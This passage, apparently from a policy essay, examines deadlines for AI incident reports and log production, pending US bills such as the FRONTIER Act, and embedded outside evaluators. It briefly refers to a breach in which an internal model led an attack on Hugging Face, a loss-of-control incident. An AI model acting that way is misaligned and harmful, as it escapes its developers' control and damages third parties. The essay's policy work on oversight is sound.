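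The 60-day deadline for the causal analysis matches the nuclear rule. The EU's code of practice for AI developers also allows 60 days for a final report, but counted from the end of the incident. Anthropic still couldn't name a single root cause after 48 days, so on 5 February the developer should be required to report what it has established, with the results of any experiments, and list what it is still testing.

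If this schedule had applied to the Hugging Face breach, counting from 20 July, it would have required a notice by 23 July, the known logs by 30 July and a causal analysis by 18 September. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 23 days before the analysis would have been due. The third stage would have helped investigators most, because it would have given them the logs 46 days before Alabama's deadline.

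### Errors, paperwork and extensions

Early reports can mislead officials. After six weeks, Anthropic withdrew its mistaken first explanation of what caused its incidents, though a factual notice wouldn't have included that explanation. Its first count, of three incidents, was also wrong. A company can reduce this risk by stating which records it has checked, so that officials don't assume the count is complete.

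Companies will put very little in a first notice if every error brings a penalty. The nuclear practice of letting operators withdraw a notice seems sensible. A regulator should accept honest corrections and reserve penalties for cases like Cruise's, where a company leaves out something important that it already knows.

A harder objection is that staff could spend more time on paperwork than on reading logs. OpenAI has answered to Alabama, California, the Federal Trade Commission, the European Commission and a Senate inquiry, and five authorities with this schedule could demand 30 separate deliveries between them. The American cyber law offers a partial solution by letting an organisation skip a report to CISA if it has reported to another federal agency that has an agreement to share the information. AI regulators could likewise accept one notice and one set of logs, and limit their own questions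 to matters that only they investigate.

A low threshold would make the burden much heavier. European privacy regulators received an average of 363 breach notices a day in the year to January 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting the duty to notify regulators to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. A full five-stage schedule would be excessive for an incident like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, where investigators could get most of what they need from the notice and one run log.

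Extensions may become routine, as they often do when a regulator sets one date for a very large request. Separate stages limit the delay, because extra time for the wider search doesn't hold up the known logs. An extension should apply to one stage and set a new date, based on figures such as how many runs remain to be read and how many people are reading them. The regulator could publish each extension without revealing the records involved, so that outsiders would know which date applied.

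### Time limits in the 2026 bills

Congress is considering several proposals for federal incident reporting, but none is law. The most detailed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. It would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, starting when they learn enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. They would have 24 hours to tell the police about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A June draft allowed 15 days for the Commerce Department report, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

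The FRONTIER Act defines incidents more broadly than California's law. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. Each day a report is late would be a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A report 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million, compared with a probable maximum of $1 million in California. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports, which would save developers some duplicate filing.

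The July text is less useful to investigators who want the underlying records. Developers could amend their reports, and the Commerce Department could require more information in them by regulation, but the reporting section sets no date for producing run logs. It doesn't require developers to preserve those logs, only audit reports and the passages they redact from published documents. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve stronger state laws, but the full text hadn't appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

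The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give companies 15 days to report to the Department of Homeland Security, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill excludes incidents that occur within structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so Broadband Breakfast doubted that it would apply to the breach that prompted it.

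Moran has also introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. According to PYMNTS, developers would have to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, and the department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious. The 48-hour limit is useful because a fast report achieves little if the agency is slow to pass it on. Most of the other proposals set no deadline for that step.

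Two newer bills focus on testing models before release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would also make developers report incidents, but Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) gives no time limit for those reports. The bill's sponsors are still asking for comments on the text, so they could easily add deadlines for preserving and producing records.

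A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated would give independent evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The period would start when they completed their assessment, so an evaluator that noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to report it. A company that was slow to supply records would also postpone the deadline. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act's reasonable-belief test is clearly better, at least on timing.

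### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who already works inside a company may be able to open the logs on the day of an incident, without waiting for a written demand. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions for regulation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that the law should require evaluators with "employee-like access". Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

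Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily started embedding outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six people from METR had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four outside organisations, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

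This kind of access could solve some of the problems with demands that set a fixed deadline. An evaluator inside the company can find out which logs exist and where they are kept. Outside scrutiny has already exposed one incomplete search, when Anthropic's staff came across the logs of its fourth incident while assembling files for METR. An evaluator could also confirm that a company had stopped deleting records, which officials can't easily check from Brussels or Montgomery.

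But these evaluators work under contracts with the companies, and a contract can stop them from examining the questions a regulator most wants answered. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the Hugging Face breach. A regulator usually has no right to an evaluator's notes unless a law or a separate demand provides one. Staff might also stop talking to evaluators who passed everything to the authorities.

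The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to give licensed evaluators "timely access" to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the evaluators would send their assessments to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. They would also have to describe any material limit on what they could see, which would have made the gaps in the Hugging Face study hard to overlook. The bill doesn't define "timely", so an evaluator and a company could still disagree about whether the logs of a break-in were due in two days or two weeks.

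MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan by Senator Maria Cantwell that would give testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents. California's November recommendations would require independent testing during training and development as well as after release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Both could give evaluators more access to internal models like the one that led the Hugging Face attack.

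The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators could pass a company's logs to a regulator most directly, since they would already work for the government. But most of the bill wouldn't take effect for 18 months, so if a version passed in January 2027, investigators would have to rely on existing powers until the middle of 2028.

Even if an evaluator could read a log, investigators would still need a formal demand, with a deadline, to get a copy that prosecutors could use in court or to make an executive answer under oath. They could reasonably set a much earlier deadline if an evaluator had already confirmed that the log existed, where the company kept it and how long it would take to copy.
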